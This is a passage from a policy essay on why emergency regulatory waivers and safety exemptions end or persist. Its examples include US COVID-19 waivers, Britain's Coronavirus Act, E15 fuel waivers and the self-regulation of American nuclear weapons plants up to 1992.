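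Even that overstates how many survived. According to Goodwin's *The Long (Un)Winding Road* (2023), the FDA had issued more than 80 such documents and had already withdrawn some of them. If all the missing ones had ended, about 35 per cent would have survived. These figures also describe what the FDA intended in 2023, when officials still had to agree on the revisions.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that wanted the waived rules gone for good, complains in *What happened to never-needed regulations* that many of them "reappeared once the emergency ended", because agencies had tied the relief to temporary emergency declarations. Its complaint gives some support to the view that most waivers end.

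### Ten waivers and what became of them

The table covers ten of the better-known American waivers as of December 2026. They aren't a representative sample.

| Waiver | Began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for missed pollution monitoring | March 2020 | Ended August 2020 |
| Hand sanitiser from new producers | March 2020 | Production ended December 2021 |
| Truck drivers' hours | March 2020 | Ended October 2022 |
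| Medical video calls on ordinary consumer apps | March 2020 | Ended May 2023, with a grace period to August |
| Medicare telehealth | March 2020 | Extended to 31 December 2027, after two lapses |
| Hospital care at home | November 2020 | Extended to 30 September 2030 |
| Remote prescribing of controlled drugs | March 2020 | Extended four times; permanent rule starts 1 January 2027 |
| Take-home methadone | March 2020 | Permanent rule issued February 2024 |
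| Remote checks of work documents | March 2020 | Ended July 2023; narrower permanent version from August 2023 |
| Takeaway cocktails | Spring 2020 | Permanent in more than 20 states, ended in some others |

### The waivers that ended

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced on 26 March 2020 that it didn't expect to penalise companies for missing routine monitoring, testing and reporting if COVID-19 was the cause and they kept a record. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade group, had asked for this kind of relief a few days earlier. Environmental groups sued in April and nine states sued in May. In late June, shortly after the administration had told its agencies to look for waivers worth keeping, the EPA set an end date of 31 August for this one.

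The economists Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson looked for harm by comparing counties with many factories that report toxic releases to counties with few. They estimated that air pollution rose about 12 per cent more in the first group after the EPA's announcement. The estimate depends on the assumption that pollution would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups, which is shaky for a spring when traffic and production were changing everywhere. The companies' own records can't confirm or refute the estimate, because the companies were allowed to skip the measurements that would show a leak.

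The FDA let distillers and other firms that had never made drugs produce hand sanitiser during the shortage. In May and June 2020, fifteen people in Arizona and New Mexico fell ill after swallowing sanitiser that contained methanol, and four died. Blaming the waiver for these deaths would be unfair, because the FDA had never permitted methanol and many of the contaminated products it found came from Mexico. Still, the many unfamiliar brands on the market may have made contaminated products harder to spot.

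At the end of 2020, the distillers lobbied against a fee of more than $14,000 that the FDA was about to charge each of them as a drug manufacturer, and HHS cancelled it. They did not lobby to keep making sanitiser. By then the usual suppliers were catching up, and most distillers could make more money from spirits.

Truck drivers carrying food, medical supplies and other relief goods got an exemption from the federal limits on working time, which normally allow 11 hours of driving in a shift. The regulator kept renewing the exemption for 31 months. It didn't require trucking companies to report how much they used it until September 2021, so its effect on crashes before then is largely unknown. In June 2020 the same regulator permanently loosened some rules on breaks and shift lengths, but it had proposed those changes in August 2019, before the pandemic.

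### The waivers that Congress kept extending

Before 2020, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, paid for remote appointments mostly in rural areas, and patients usually had to travel to an approved clinic for them. The Department of Health and Human Services waived these limits in March 2020. Congress has since extended the waiver several times, but twice it acted only after the waiver had expired. The first lapse ran from 1 October to 12 November 2025, during a government shutdown, and the second from 30 January to 3 February 2026. Medicare covered both gaps retroactively, so the lapses changed little in the long term, though they caused a lot of worry.

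Remote appointments remained useful to some patients after the danger had passed. KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026) reports that the share of eligible patients in traditional Medicare who had one rose from 6.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2020 to 46.7 per cent in the second, and was 12.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. Government inspectors examining bills from the pandemic's first year found that only 0.2 per cent of telehealth providers billed in ways that posed a high risk to Medicare. This finding is reassuring about fraud, but it doesn't show how many diagnoses doctors missed in remote appointments.

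One reason Congress hasn't made all of telehealth permanent, despite support from both parties, is the way it counts costs. AAHKS, an association of hip and knee surgeons, supports a permanent law but says in *Congress Passes Health Care Priorities* that the ten-year cost is more than Congress can easily offset. Suppose, with invented figures, that telehealth adds $3 billion a year to spending. Congress would then need to find $6 billion of savings elsewhere for a two-year extension, but $30 billion for a permanent law. This gives legislators a reason to extend the waiver two years at a time, even if they expect to keep renewing it forever.

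Mental health treatment is an exception. In a law passed at the end of 2020, Congress permanently lifted the limits on where patients could receive it remotely. The law also requires occasional in-person visits, but Congress has kept postponing that requirement.

Hospital care at home is much closer to a safety exemption. Hospitals in the scheme treat people at home who would otherwise occupy a ward bed. The *Acute Hospital Care at Home Data Release Fact Sheet* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists the requirements CMS waived: nursing on the premises at all hours, the immediate availability of a registered nurse, and the building and fire-safety standards. More than 413 hospitals in 39 states have joined, according to Digital Health Insights.

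The agency requires every hospital to report, weekly or monthly, how many patients it had to move back to a ward and how many died unexpectedly, a condition that most pandemic waivers lacked. Before the pandemic, a small randomised trial in Boston found that patients treated at home cost less and returned to hospital less often. In 2024 the agency told Congress that home patients generally had lower death rates than comparable patients on wards. Some of that difference is probably because hospitals choose stable patients for the scheme.

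The scheme also has powerful supporters. The American Medical Association (AMA) "fought for" the latest extension, according to *Lawmakers extend CMS hospital-at-home waiver for five years* (Henry, 2026), an article for the AMA's own news service. The American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade association, has lobbied for it too, and its *Fact Sheet* (2024) complains of a series of short extensions, one for only 90 days. When the waiver lapsed at the end of September 2025, hospitals had to discharge their home patients or bring them back to a ward. Administrators who went through that have a good reason to prefer a five-year extension to a six-month one, regardless of what the death rates show.

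### The waivers that became permanent

A 2008 law generally requires American doctors to examine a patient in person before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet. Congress named it after Ryan Haight, an 18-year-old who died from an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller. He got the drug from an online pharmacy, prescribed by a doctor who had never examined him. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) waived the examination requirement in March 2020.

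In February 2023 the DEA proposed to restore much of the old restriction. It received a record 38,000 comments, according to Mondaq's *DEA Appears Close To Finalizing Telemedicine Special Registration* (2026), and extended the waiver four times instead. The permanent version, DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), came out on 2 December 2026. Doctors who prescribe to patients they have never met will need a special registration. They must see the patient on video, with an exception for some addiction treatment, and check state databases for other prescriptions. A transitional provision largely preserves the current arrangements until 15 August 2027.

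The new rule is stricter than the waiver but looser than the DEA's January 2025 proposal. Holland & Knight's *DEA Finalizes Special Registration For Telemedicine* (2026) lists the proposed safeguards that the DEA dropped, including a cap on the share of the most tightly controlled medicines that a doctor could prescribe remotely, and a separate registration for online platforms. The DEA concluded that the cap could cut patients off from treatment. Dropping the platform registration is harder to understand, because in 2024 federal prosecutors charged two executives of Done, an online company, with illegally distributing stimulants through remote prescriptions. Doctors also don't have to send the DEA annual figures until 2032.

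Another law firm, Foley & Lardner, takes the changes as a sign that the DEA listened to the telehealth industry's trade associations (*DEA Special Registration For Telemedicine Rule*, 2026). That is probably right, but the pandemic may deserve less credit for the rule than it gets. Congress provided for a special registration in the 2008 law and later set a deadline of October 2019, which the DEA missed, so the rule was already overdue when the pandemic began.

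Before the pandemic, most methadone patients had to visit a clinic almost every day to take the drug under supervision. A COVID-19 waiver allowed stable patients to take home up to 28 days' supply, and HHS made a version of this permanent in 2024. Government researchers had found that methadone's share of overdose deaths fell between 2019 and 2021. The share fell partly because fentanyl deaths were rising so fast, but if take-home doses had caused a large rise in methadone deaths, it should have shown up.

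Employers in the United States must inspect documents proving that a new employee may work in the country. A pandemic waiver let employers working remotely do this by video or email. The waiver did not require them to enroll in E-Verify, a government system that checks workers' details against official records, but the permanent version does.

State legislatures decided whether takeaway cocktails would stay legal. Restaurants had lost their indoor customers, and they and distillers asked for permission to sell mixed drinks to go. Iowa made this permanent in June 2020, when there can't have been much evidence about its effects on drinking or driving. In New York, the permission ended abruptly in June 2021 with the state's emergency. Liquor shops there opposed bringing it back, but the legislature restored it for three years in April 2022.

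### Britain's two-year limit

Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week in March 2020, with a sunset clause that ended most of it after two years. The House of Commons also had to vote every six months on whether the temporary parts should continue. Members could only accept or reject those parts as a whole, and never rejected them. Ministers ordered England's lockdowns under a 1984 public health law, not under the Coronavirus Act.

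Ministers could end provisions of the Act early, and often did. One provision would have let a single doctor, instead of two, recommend detaining someone for mental health treatment. It never came into force in England, and ministers removed it in December 2020. Another allowed English councils to set aside some of their duties to assess and support disabled and older people. Eight councils used it, all in the first few months, and it ended in July 2021. By the government's count, half of the Act's 40 temporary UK-wide provisions had ended before the two years were up. Another 16 ended on schedule in March 2022, and the government extended the remaining four for up to six months while Parliament passed permanent laws, mainly on remote court hearings.

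The Act's measures ended much more cleanly than most American waivers, partly because of the sunset clause. But the Act also suspended a rule in England and Wales that a second doctor had to confirm the cause of death before a cremation, since cremation would destroy any evidence of murder. When the Act expired, the government abolished this check through separate regulations.

The second signature had failed as a safeguard before. Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients, regularly obtained it from colleagues. The government was also planning a better system, in which independent medical examiners review deaths, but this didn't become compulsory until September 2024. Removing the old check may well have been justified, but its replacement wasn't legally required for another two and a half years.

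### Did the waivers stay because they worked?

Some waivers may have lasted because officials learned that they worked well, or because organised groups benefited from them. Telehealth and hospital care at home fit both explanations, since patients use them, the evidence on safety is fairly good, and doctors and hospitals lobby for them. Studying these two cases in more detail therefore can't show which explanation mattered more.

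The more useful cases are those where learning and lobbying would lead to different outcomes. The methadone waivers are evidence for learning, because people in addiction treatment have little political influence, although some doctors and patient groups did campaign for them. Takeaway cocktails are evidence for lobbying, since states began making them permanent before anyone could have learned much. The EPA's policy is evidence against a simple version of the lobbying explanation, because the oil industry's waiver lasted only five months even though the industry is extremely well organised.

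The EPA case has other possible explanations. The policy's opponents were organised too, and they included state governments with lawyers. The policy was also narrow. A company had to show that COVID-19 had caused each missed test, so the waiver became less useful as staff returned to work. Success isn't enough to make a waiver permanent either. The hand sanitiser waiver was no longer needed because it had helped to relieve the shortage.

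The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Fate of ‘Never Needed’ Regulations* says that many of the reforms free-market campaigners promoted in the pandemic "were the same ones free marketers had been promoting for years". This resembles the method Tushnet describes, except that here outsiders tried to use the crisis to remove rules, instead of officials using it to gain powers. By the group's own account, the effort mostly failed. The hospitals were much better than the think tanks at getting Congress to act before the emergency ended.

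The need for an extension also distorts the evidence. A useful waiver that nobody lobbied to keep would have ended quietly, so we would probably never have heard of it, and it might not have been studied. GAO, the audit office of Congress, surveyed 24 agencies and found that 15 had assessed at least one of their relaxed rules, but only ten had used an assessment to make a decision. Officials said they hadn't assessed some of the others because those were meant to be temporary. Good evidence is therefore more likely to exist for waivers that somebody hoped to keep, which makes learning look more important than it may have been.

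An inventory made at the time could have corrected for this. McLaughlin, Mitchell and Thierer (2022) proposed a commission, modelled on the one that chose which American military bases to close, to identify and study every rule that agencies had revised or suspended in the pandemic. They mainly wanted to get rid of unnecessary rules. But if the commission had also recorded who asked for each waiver to continue, it would have identified the waivers that worked well but had no lobby, and we could check how many of those survived.

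## Why safety exemptions may persist when controls do not

The main reason to suspect that safety exemptions last longer than controls is that people are less likely to notice them. American drivers noticed wartime petrol rationing every time they filled up, but if inspectors stop visiting a chemical plant, the people living nearby may notice nothing until there is an accident.

So far, it is only a suspicion that safety exemptions outlast controls. Many COVID-19 waivers ended, and policies of all kinds tend to last. *How long do policy changes matter*, a study of more than 800 American state policies put to close referendums since 1900, estimates that passing a policy raises the chance that it is in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. A long-lived exemption may therefore not be evidence that exemptions are especially persistent.

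### One plant and one suspended rule

Suppose a government suspends a safety rule at a chemical plant during a war. To use invented figures, the exemption saves the owner $10 million a year and adds a 1 in 500 chance each year of an accident costing $10 billion. The expected loss is $10 billion divided by 500, or $20 million a year, which is twice the saving. The government should therefore restore the rule unless the war effort badly needs the plant's output.

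This accident has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year, so the chance of avoiding it for ten years is 0.998^10, or about 98 per cent. Even over fifty years, the chance is about 90 per cent. A minister who reviews the exemption after a decade will therefore almost certainly see $100 million saved and no accident, and restoring the rule will look like spending $10 million a year to prevent something that doesn't happen.

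The clean record should hardly change the minister's mind. Suppose she first thought it equally likely that the rule prevented the 1 in 500 risk and that it prevented nothing. If the rule is useless, a decade without this accident is certain. If the rule works, such a decade is still 98 per cent likely. The probability that the rule is useless rises from 50 per cent to 1/(1 + 0.98), or about 50.5 per cent. Raising it to 75 per cent would take roughly 550 years without the accident.

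The owner has even less reason to worry. If the company is worth $1 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $2 million a year, compared with a saving of $10 million, and it could accept every number above and still want to keep the exemption.

### Why the neighbours might not object

Even neighbours who knew the figures might do nothing. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, argues that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, because each gets the benefit of a successful campaign whether or not they helped. Someone who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members, but only a millionth in a group of a million. The owner of the invented plant gets the whole $10 million, while each of a million people sharing the risk equally bears an expected loss of $20 a year, which hardly justifies an afternoon at a public hearing.

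Olson allows two exceptions. A group may be small enough for its members to bargain with each other, or it may have "selective incentives", which reward people who contribute or punish those who don't. Making union membership a condition of employment is one such incentive. He adds that skilled workers usually form unions before less skilled workers do. That fits the success of Britain's skilled engineers in 1919.

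But drivers and shoppers are also large, unorganised groups, and Olson himself gives consumers as an example of people who rarely organise, so his theory alone doesn't explain why rationing ended. Voters who are tired of rationing can blame the government at the next election without joining anything, but they can't do that over a suspended inspection they have never heard of. The argument therefore depends on people being unaware of the exemptions as well as numerous and unorganised. It would be weakened if exemptions ended just as often when only a scattered public bore the risk as when union members did.

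### How people get used to a risk

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, when a booster rocket seal failed and all seven astronauts died. Engineers had known for years that hot gas sometimes eroded these rubber seals, called O-rings. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the engineers' repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to see the erosion as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which departures from a norm become an ordinary part of how an organisation works. In *System Effects*, she adds that parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so the erosion did not stand out as a warning.

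The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found the same reasoning in NASA's records. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman describes how the rings were not supposed to erode at all, yet when gas had eaten a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test, officials called this a safety factor of three.

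Feynman also shows how a rule can weaken without anyone repealing it. The original practice was to approve an engine for a given running time only after two sample engines had run for twice as long without failing. NASA first applied this to separate parts instead of whole engines. It then let certain turbine blades run for up to 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had already found cracks in blades at that point. Finally, NASA stopped counting a cracked blade as a failure unless it broke.

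Unlike the invented plant, which gives no warnings, NASA had warnings and was explaining them away. Feynman points out that a system with a serious failure rate usually shows troubles and near failures before it fails. An exemption that lets measurement continue could therefore produce useful evidence long before a disaster. An exemption from measuring, like the EPA's in 2020, also removes that evidence.

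If Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance applies to emergency exemptions, officials will become less willing to restore a rule the longer nothing goes wrong. This is an inference, because Vaughan wasn't writing about such exemptions. Several COVID-19 waivers ended without a disaster to prompt it, so a clean safety record evidently isn't enough to keep an exemption in place.

### Once the plant has been rebuilt

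The economists Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris argue that the usual account of interest groups doesn't explain why an owner who can lobby well enough to keep an exemption didn't get one before the war. Higgs would answer that the crisis weakened the opposition. Coate and Morris's own answer, in *Policy Persistence* (1995), is that firms spend money to take advantage of a policy and then have more to lose if it ends.

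Suppose the owner of the hypothetical plant has to spend $4 million on new equipment to use the exemption, and another $4 million to go back. Before the owner converts the plant, one year of the exemption is worth $6 million ($10 million minus $4 million). Afterward, another year is worth $14 million ($10 million plus $4 million), because the owner has already paid for the first conversion and the exemption avoids the second. If successful lobbying costs $9 million, the owner won't lobby for a new exemption but will lobby to keep an existing one.

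The gap between the two values is always twice the cost of switching. In the model, lobbying also becomes cheaper after the conversion, because an official who cares at all about the economy sees converting back as a waste. If switching costs nothing, past policy has no effect on current policy. Coate and Morris therefore expect policies to last longer where firms have sunk more money into them. A waiver that lets a company file a report late should be easier to end than one around which the company has designed a production line or signed ten-year supply contracts. If both kinds lasted equally long, that would count against the theory.

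Their result depends on the assumption, taken from Olson, that only the firm lobbies. If the citizens could organise and offer the official something for ending the policy, they would outbid the firm whenever the policy cost them more than it earned the firm.

Regulators can also find it hard to resume inspections after an exemption, because inspectors without enough work find other jobs and take their knowledge of particular plants with them. If an agency loses a fifth of its experienced inspectors each year and hires nobody, about a third are left after five years. These figures are invented too, and there is much less direct evidence for this mechanism than for the others. A regulator that resumed thorough inspections within a few months of the end of a long exemption would be good evidence against it. The EPA's monitoring policy is a poor test, because few inspectors would have left in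 the five months it lasted.

A related problem is that nobody may have built the means of checking compliance. In February 2026 the EPA repealed a 2024 rule on toxic emissions from power plants. According to Harvard EELP's *EPA Weakened Mercury Emissions Standards for Oil- and Coal- Fired Power Plants* (2026), the rule would have required continuous monitoring systems. A future government that wanted to restore the stricter standard would also have to get the monitors installed.

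### Secrecy and the next threat

A government can keep a safety exemption secret because only the regulator and the exempted firm need to know about it, whereas people have to know about rationing to obey it. American nuclear weapons plants are the best-known example of what secrecy can hide, but partial secrecy can matter too.

In April 2025 President Trump exempted many coal-fired power plants from the 2024 emissions rule for two years. Holland & Knight (2025) explain that the law requires the president to find that the necessary technology isn't available and that an exemption is in the interest of national security. The American Public Power Association noted that the EPA published the names of the exempted facilities but not the exact grounds for each exemption. An opponent who doesn't know why a plant needed an exemption will struggle to prove that it no longer needs one. If exemptions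 with published grounds lasted as long as those without, secrecy would matter less than this suggests.

Officials can also prolong an exemption by citing a new threat. American law restricts summer sales of E15, petrol with up to 15 per cent ethanol, because its vapours contribute to smog. The EPA can waive the limit in an emergency, but only for 20 days at a time. Winston & Strawn's *EPA issues new emergency E15 waiver and Renewable Fuel Standard rule* calculates that covering a summer takes about seven consecutive waivers. The EPA has covered the summer this way every year since 2022. The Biden administration cited the war in Ukraine, and the Trump administration now cites war in the Middle East, according to E&E News' *EPA hands biofuels industry small win with E15 waiver*.

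Both wars disrupted fuel supplies, but "market disruption" is such a broad reason that officials can find an example in almost any year. Mountain Media News' *Year-round ethanol blend bill passed by US House faces uncertain Senate path* gives the average price of petrol as $4.55 a gallon in May 2026 and $3.20 a year earlier. The EPA waived the limit in both summers. If it refused to renew the waiver in a calm year while corn growers were still asking for it, that would be evidence against this mechanism.

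E15 also doesn't quite fit Coate and Morris's argument. The head of the Renewable Fuels Association, the ethanol industry's trade group, complains in Bloomberg's *Trump EPA Allows Summer Sales of Higher-Ethanol Gasoline* (2026) that short waivers don't persuade new retailers to sell the fuel. The waivers have continued anyway, though farmers and ethanol producers had invested heavily before the first one. The House voted 218 to 203 in May 2026 to allow year-round sales permanently. In early December the industry was still lobbying Congress for a deal, according to AgWired's *Ethanol Stakeholders Push Congress for E15* (2026).

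### What can bring a rule back

An accident should be the surest way to end an exemption. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines jet near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. Aircraft in crowded airspace must carry equipment that broadcasts their position, but the Army has an exemption for military operations. Funk (2026) reports in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* that security concerns were the reason the helicopter wasn't broadcasting, even though it was only on a training flight.

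Congress has struggled to end even this exemption. The Senate unanimously passed a bill to do so in December 2025, with the Pentagon's support. Days before the House voted in February, the Pentagon withdrew its support, citing costs and "operational security risks", and the bill fell one vote short of the two thirds it needed, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. The House passed its own bill in April by 396 votes to 10. AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act* describes a version that would require helicopters training near Washington to broadcast unless they had a waiver or were on a "sensitive mission". By mid-November negotiators had agreed on the rules for civilian aircraft but not for military aircraft.

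The exemption does not fully explain the collision. Federal investigators identified problems with helicopter routes and separation as the probable cause. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* adds that the helicopter was sending information through a different transponder, and that the jet had no equipment to receive other aircraft's broadcasts directly. Most large accidents have several causes, so defenders of an exemption can usually point to another cause.

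The pilots' union has pressed Congress to cover both military and civilian aircraft. Its members fit Olson's exception well because they were already organised and face the danger themselves. Workers at an exempted plant could lobby in the same way if they had a union and knew which checks had stopped.

Rival firms have the money to fight an exemption, and sometimes they win. During Trump's first term, the EPA tried to allow year-round sales of E15 by regulation, but a group of refiners sued and a federal court struck down the rule. But opponents of an exemption can't count on rivals to fight it. A competitor of the hypothetical plant that still spends $10 million a year complying with the rule can campaign to restore it or ask for the same exemption, which may be easier. Parts of the petroleum industry now join farmers in supporting permanent E15.

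Courts can also lose the chance to rule on an exemption. Environmental groups challenged the two-year coal exemption, but the EPA repealed the 2024 rule more than a year before the exemption was due to begin, which made the relief permanent. The government then argued that the case was moot, according to Mealey's *EPA Repeals Air Emissions Rule; Suit Challenging Exemption Proclamation In Limbo* (2026).

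Insurance could lead the owner to give up the exemption without any accident or lawsuit. An insurer that had to cover the full $10 billion would charge the hypothetical plant at least $20 million a year for the extra risk, so the owner would lose money by keeping the exemption. But the law would have to require the owner to buy that much cover. If the owner insures only the $1 billion it could lose, the extra premium might be about $2 million, and the owner would keep the exemption.

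### When an exemption should be expected to end

An exemption is most likely to end when firms can return to the old rule cheaply, as the distillers who made hand sanitiser in 2020 could. It should also end more easily if it has been short enough that the inspectors are still in place, and if the emergency that justified it has a recognisable end.

The effect of an exemption is easier to detect if many sites use it and somebody keeps measuring. If a hundred plants each ran the invented 1 in 500 annual risk, the chance of a decade without an accident would be only about 14 per cent. A clean record would be real evidence that the rule was unnecessary, and if the rule was needed, people would probably find out within a few years.

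Opponents need to know about the exemption and have an organisation that can fight it. The EPA's monitoring policy had such opponents, and it cost companies little to start testing again. Waivers that the exempted firms don't want, or no longer need, can end without any opposition.

A safety exemption is least likely to end when it covers the risk of a rare catastrophe, applies to one or two sites that have rebuilt around the looser standard, and was granted for reasons that officials keep secret. Waiting for evidence of danger won't help, because the first clear evidence may be the accident. Such an exemption will probably end before an accident only if its original terms restore the rule on a fixed date and any extension needs approval from someone other than the firm and the official who granted the exemption.

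## Nuclear weapons plants outside environmental and safety law

For about forty years, the plants that made American nuclear weapons wrote most of their own rules on toxic waste and radiation and judged their own compliance. This exemption began as a wartime shortcut at remote sites whose work was secret. The plants came to depend on it and nobody had set an end date, so it had almost everything that makes such an exemption hard to end. Even so, most of it ended between 1984 and 1992. One large part remains, and since 2025 the Energy Department has used it to authorise new commercial reactors.

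### From a wartime habit to a statute

The Manhattan Project, the army programme that built the first atomic bombs, kept its factories away from the state and city health departments that would normally have reviewed them. *Closing the Circle* (Gosling and Fehner, 1994), the Energy Department's own draft history, describes how the project set its own standards and exposure limits. Its managers took radiation seriously enough to hire specialists to screen workers and test the air and water, but they were much less concerned about waste. At Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington state, the contractor Du Pont put its most dangerous liquids in underground tanks as a stopgap, and officials expected to find a proper solution after the war. The government agreed to take ownership of the waste, an early form of the protection that nuclear contractors still have.

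The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the plants to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which had to produce weapons material and also judge whether it was doing so safely. In 1947 the commission sent a board of mostly outside experts to visit the sites. They praised the protection of workers from radiation on most production projects but were alarmed by the waste. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, was discharging radioactive and toxic liquids into a river upstream of a major water intake, and Los Alamos was dumping its waste in nearby canyons. Two sanitary engineers, Abel Wolman and Arthur Gorman, pointed out that people had accepted the wartime shortcuts on the understanding that better controls would follow.

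They asked for a health division at headquarters, and the board wanted close contact with state health authorities. The commission never created the division. A month after the board's final report in April 1948, representatives of the commission's laboratories voted to let each laboratory solve its own waste problems. By then the Cold War had begun, and the commission was starting work on a series of new plants. Around 1950 its officials put the total investment in waste facilities at $100 million, roughly $1.3 billion in today's money, and they thought the running costs of $3 million to $5 million a year were fairly high.

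The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under licences from the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission's own weapons plants needed no licence, and the act let the commission set whatever safety rules it considered necessary for them. In 1974 Congress split the commission, largely because it had a conflict of interest in both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The National Academies' *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) explains that the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the regulation of commercial uses, while the weapons side, which soon became part of the Energy Department, continued to regulate itself.

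### The waste and water laws of the 1970s

In 1976 Congress passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, which requires a permit to treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste. The act expressly covers federal sites, but a clause lets the Atomic Energy Act override it wherever the two are inconsistent. When the EPA issued its first rules in 1980, the Energy Department concluded that this clause exempted the weapons plants completely, and the EPA accepted that. The Defense Department, which also had secrets to protect, interpreted the waste law as applying to its own facilities.

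The weapons plants had internal waste standards, and the EPA had limited access to them. But the Energy Department refused to recognise any EPA or state authority over its hazardous waste.

According to the Justice Department's *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1984), the Energy Department never disputed that the Clean Water Act applied to it, but it interpreted its permits very broadly. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, which made weapons parts, had a 1974 permit to discharge pollutants at four points. The plant also had more than 200 pipes running into a creek, and the department argued that the permit covered every discharge from the site.

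### Mercury at Oak Ridge

A few months after a federal employee complained of pollution at Oak Ridge, the department admitted in May 1983 that Y-12 had released two million pounds (about 900 tonnes) of mercury between 1950 and 1977. Two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued in September, and the state of Tennessee joined them. That autumn the EPA also changed its position, under William Ruckelshaus, the new head President Reagan had brought in after a scandal over the agency's hazardous waste programme.

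The department gave the court three reasons why the two laws were inconsistent: the Atomic Energy Act kept states from regulating its activities, gave it the power to set safety standards, and protected nuclear secrets that the waste law would expose. In *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. Hodel*, a federal judge in Tennessee rejected all three (Taylor, 1984). State rules under other environmental laws already applied to Y-12, so state regulation couldn't in itself be inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act. The department's power to set standards wasn't exclusive, and it had offered no evidence that a waste permit would reveal anything classified.

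Taylor added that if secrecy was a problem, the waste law let the president exempt a site. Apparently nobody had asked him to. Such an exemption lasts a year and needs the president's signature, but the department had read the law as exempting it indefinitely without one. Two months before the ruling, the Justice Department had also concluded that the claim of total exemption was wrong.

The ruling ordered the department to apply for waste and water permits. It imposed no fine and didn't order Y-12 to stop polluting, partly because the country's nuclear defence depended on the plant. The ruling legally bound only Y-12, but the EPA applied it nationwide. In August 1984 the department accepted that the waste law covered its ordinary hazardous waste.

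The department then tried to keep the exemption for mixed waste, which contains both hazardous chemicals and radioactive material. This would have exempted two thirds of the waste streams at Savannah River, a weapons site in South Carolina, from the law again. In November 1985 the department issued a rule that redefined most mixed waste as nuclear "byproduct material". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission objected, the nation's governors asked for a state role, and seventy members of Congress called for the rule's withdrawal. On 1 May 1987, three years after losing in court, the department gave in. It now regulates the radioactive part of such waste, while the EPA or a state regulates the chemical part. Thompson and Goo (1993) argue in *Mixed Waste* that the two laws take conflicting approaches to the same waste.

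### A safety board that could only advise

None of this gave outsiders any say over nuclear accidents. Pressure to change that came from events at Fernald, a uranium plant in Ohio, which announced in December 1984 that it had released 275 pounds of uranium dust in a month. Workers and their unions complained that nobody had told them. Senator John Glenn of Ohio responded by sponsoring a bill for an independent oversight board.

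The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 added to the pressure because one of Hanford's reactors also used graphite. The department asked the National Academies to review its production reactors, and their committee reported in October 1987 that weak management had led to "a loose-knit system of largely self-regulated contractors". In August 1988 a Savannah River reactor had unexpected power surges during a restart. One of the department's safety officials wrote that some senior managers seemed to presume reactors were safe until someone showed otherwise, an attitude he compared to the space programme's before Challenger.

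Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board a few weeks after the surges, as part of the annual defence bill. The board could investigate the plants and make recommendations, but it couldn't issue orders to the department. Glenn had wanted the board to have binding powers. The department had endorsed independent oversight in 1987, then objected when it saw that Glenn's board could overrule the energy secretary. The armed services committees also kept the Pantex weapons assembly plant in Texas outside the board's jurisdiction.

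### The raid on Rocky Flats

On 6 June 1989, FBI agents and environmental investigators seized records at Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. They were looking for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell International, the contractor, pleaded guilty to ten charges and in 1992 agreed to a fine of $18.5 million. It argued in its defence that it couldn't comply with environmental law and also produce as much as the Energy Department ordered.

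The raid showed that people who ran a weapons plant could face prosecution, though it didn't change any statute. Within weeks the department promised security clearances to inspectors from the EPA and the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It also agreed to pay Colorado for monitoring. Energy Secretary James Watkins announced that at least 51 per cent of each contractor's performance fee would depend on environmental, safety and health compliance, up from roughly 20 per cent.

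Watkins sent inspection teams to 35 sites. When the department reviewed the first sixteen inspections in May 1991, it found that its field offices weren't supervising contractors closely enough and that it was struggling to hire qualified staff. Four years after accepting the waste law in full, the department still lacked some of the staff needed to apply that law. This supports the idea that restoring normal practice takes much longer than legally ending an exemption, though the department was mostly building routines that had never existed.

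### Fines that a state couldn't collect

Ohio wanted to fine the Department of Energy for past violations at its Fernald plant. In Department of Energy v. Ohio, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in April 1992 that Congress had not clearly given up the federal government's immunity from such fines. A court could order the department to comply and fine it for disobeying the order, but a state could not fine it for past violations. The department therefore had little to lose by letting a plant pollute until someone caught it.

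Congress reversed most of this within six months. The Federal Facility Compliance Act, which President George H. W. Bush signed in October 1992, let states fine federal sites under the waste law and gave the EPA power to issue orders against them. The department got three years before it could be fined for storing mixed waste it had no way to treat, and it had to write a treatment plan for each site. The act didn't amend the Clean Water Act, so states still can't fine a federal site for past water pollution.

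### Did the end of the Cold War do it?

The dates rule out the simplest version of this explanation. The department lost in court in 1984 and conceded on mixed waste two and a half years before the Berlin Wall opened. Congress created the safety board in 1988. In January 1989 the department was still planning two new reactors to make weapons material and assumed the weapons programme would stay about the same size.

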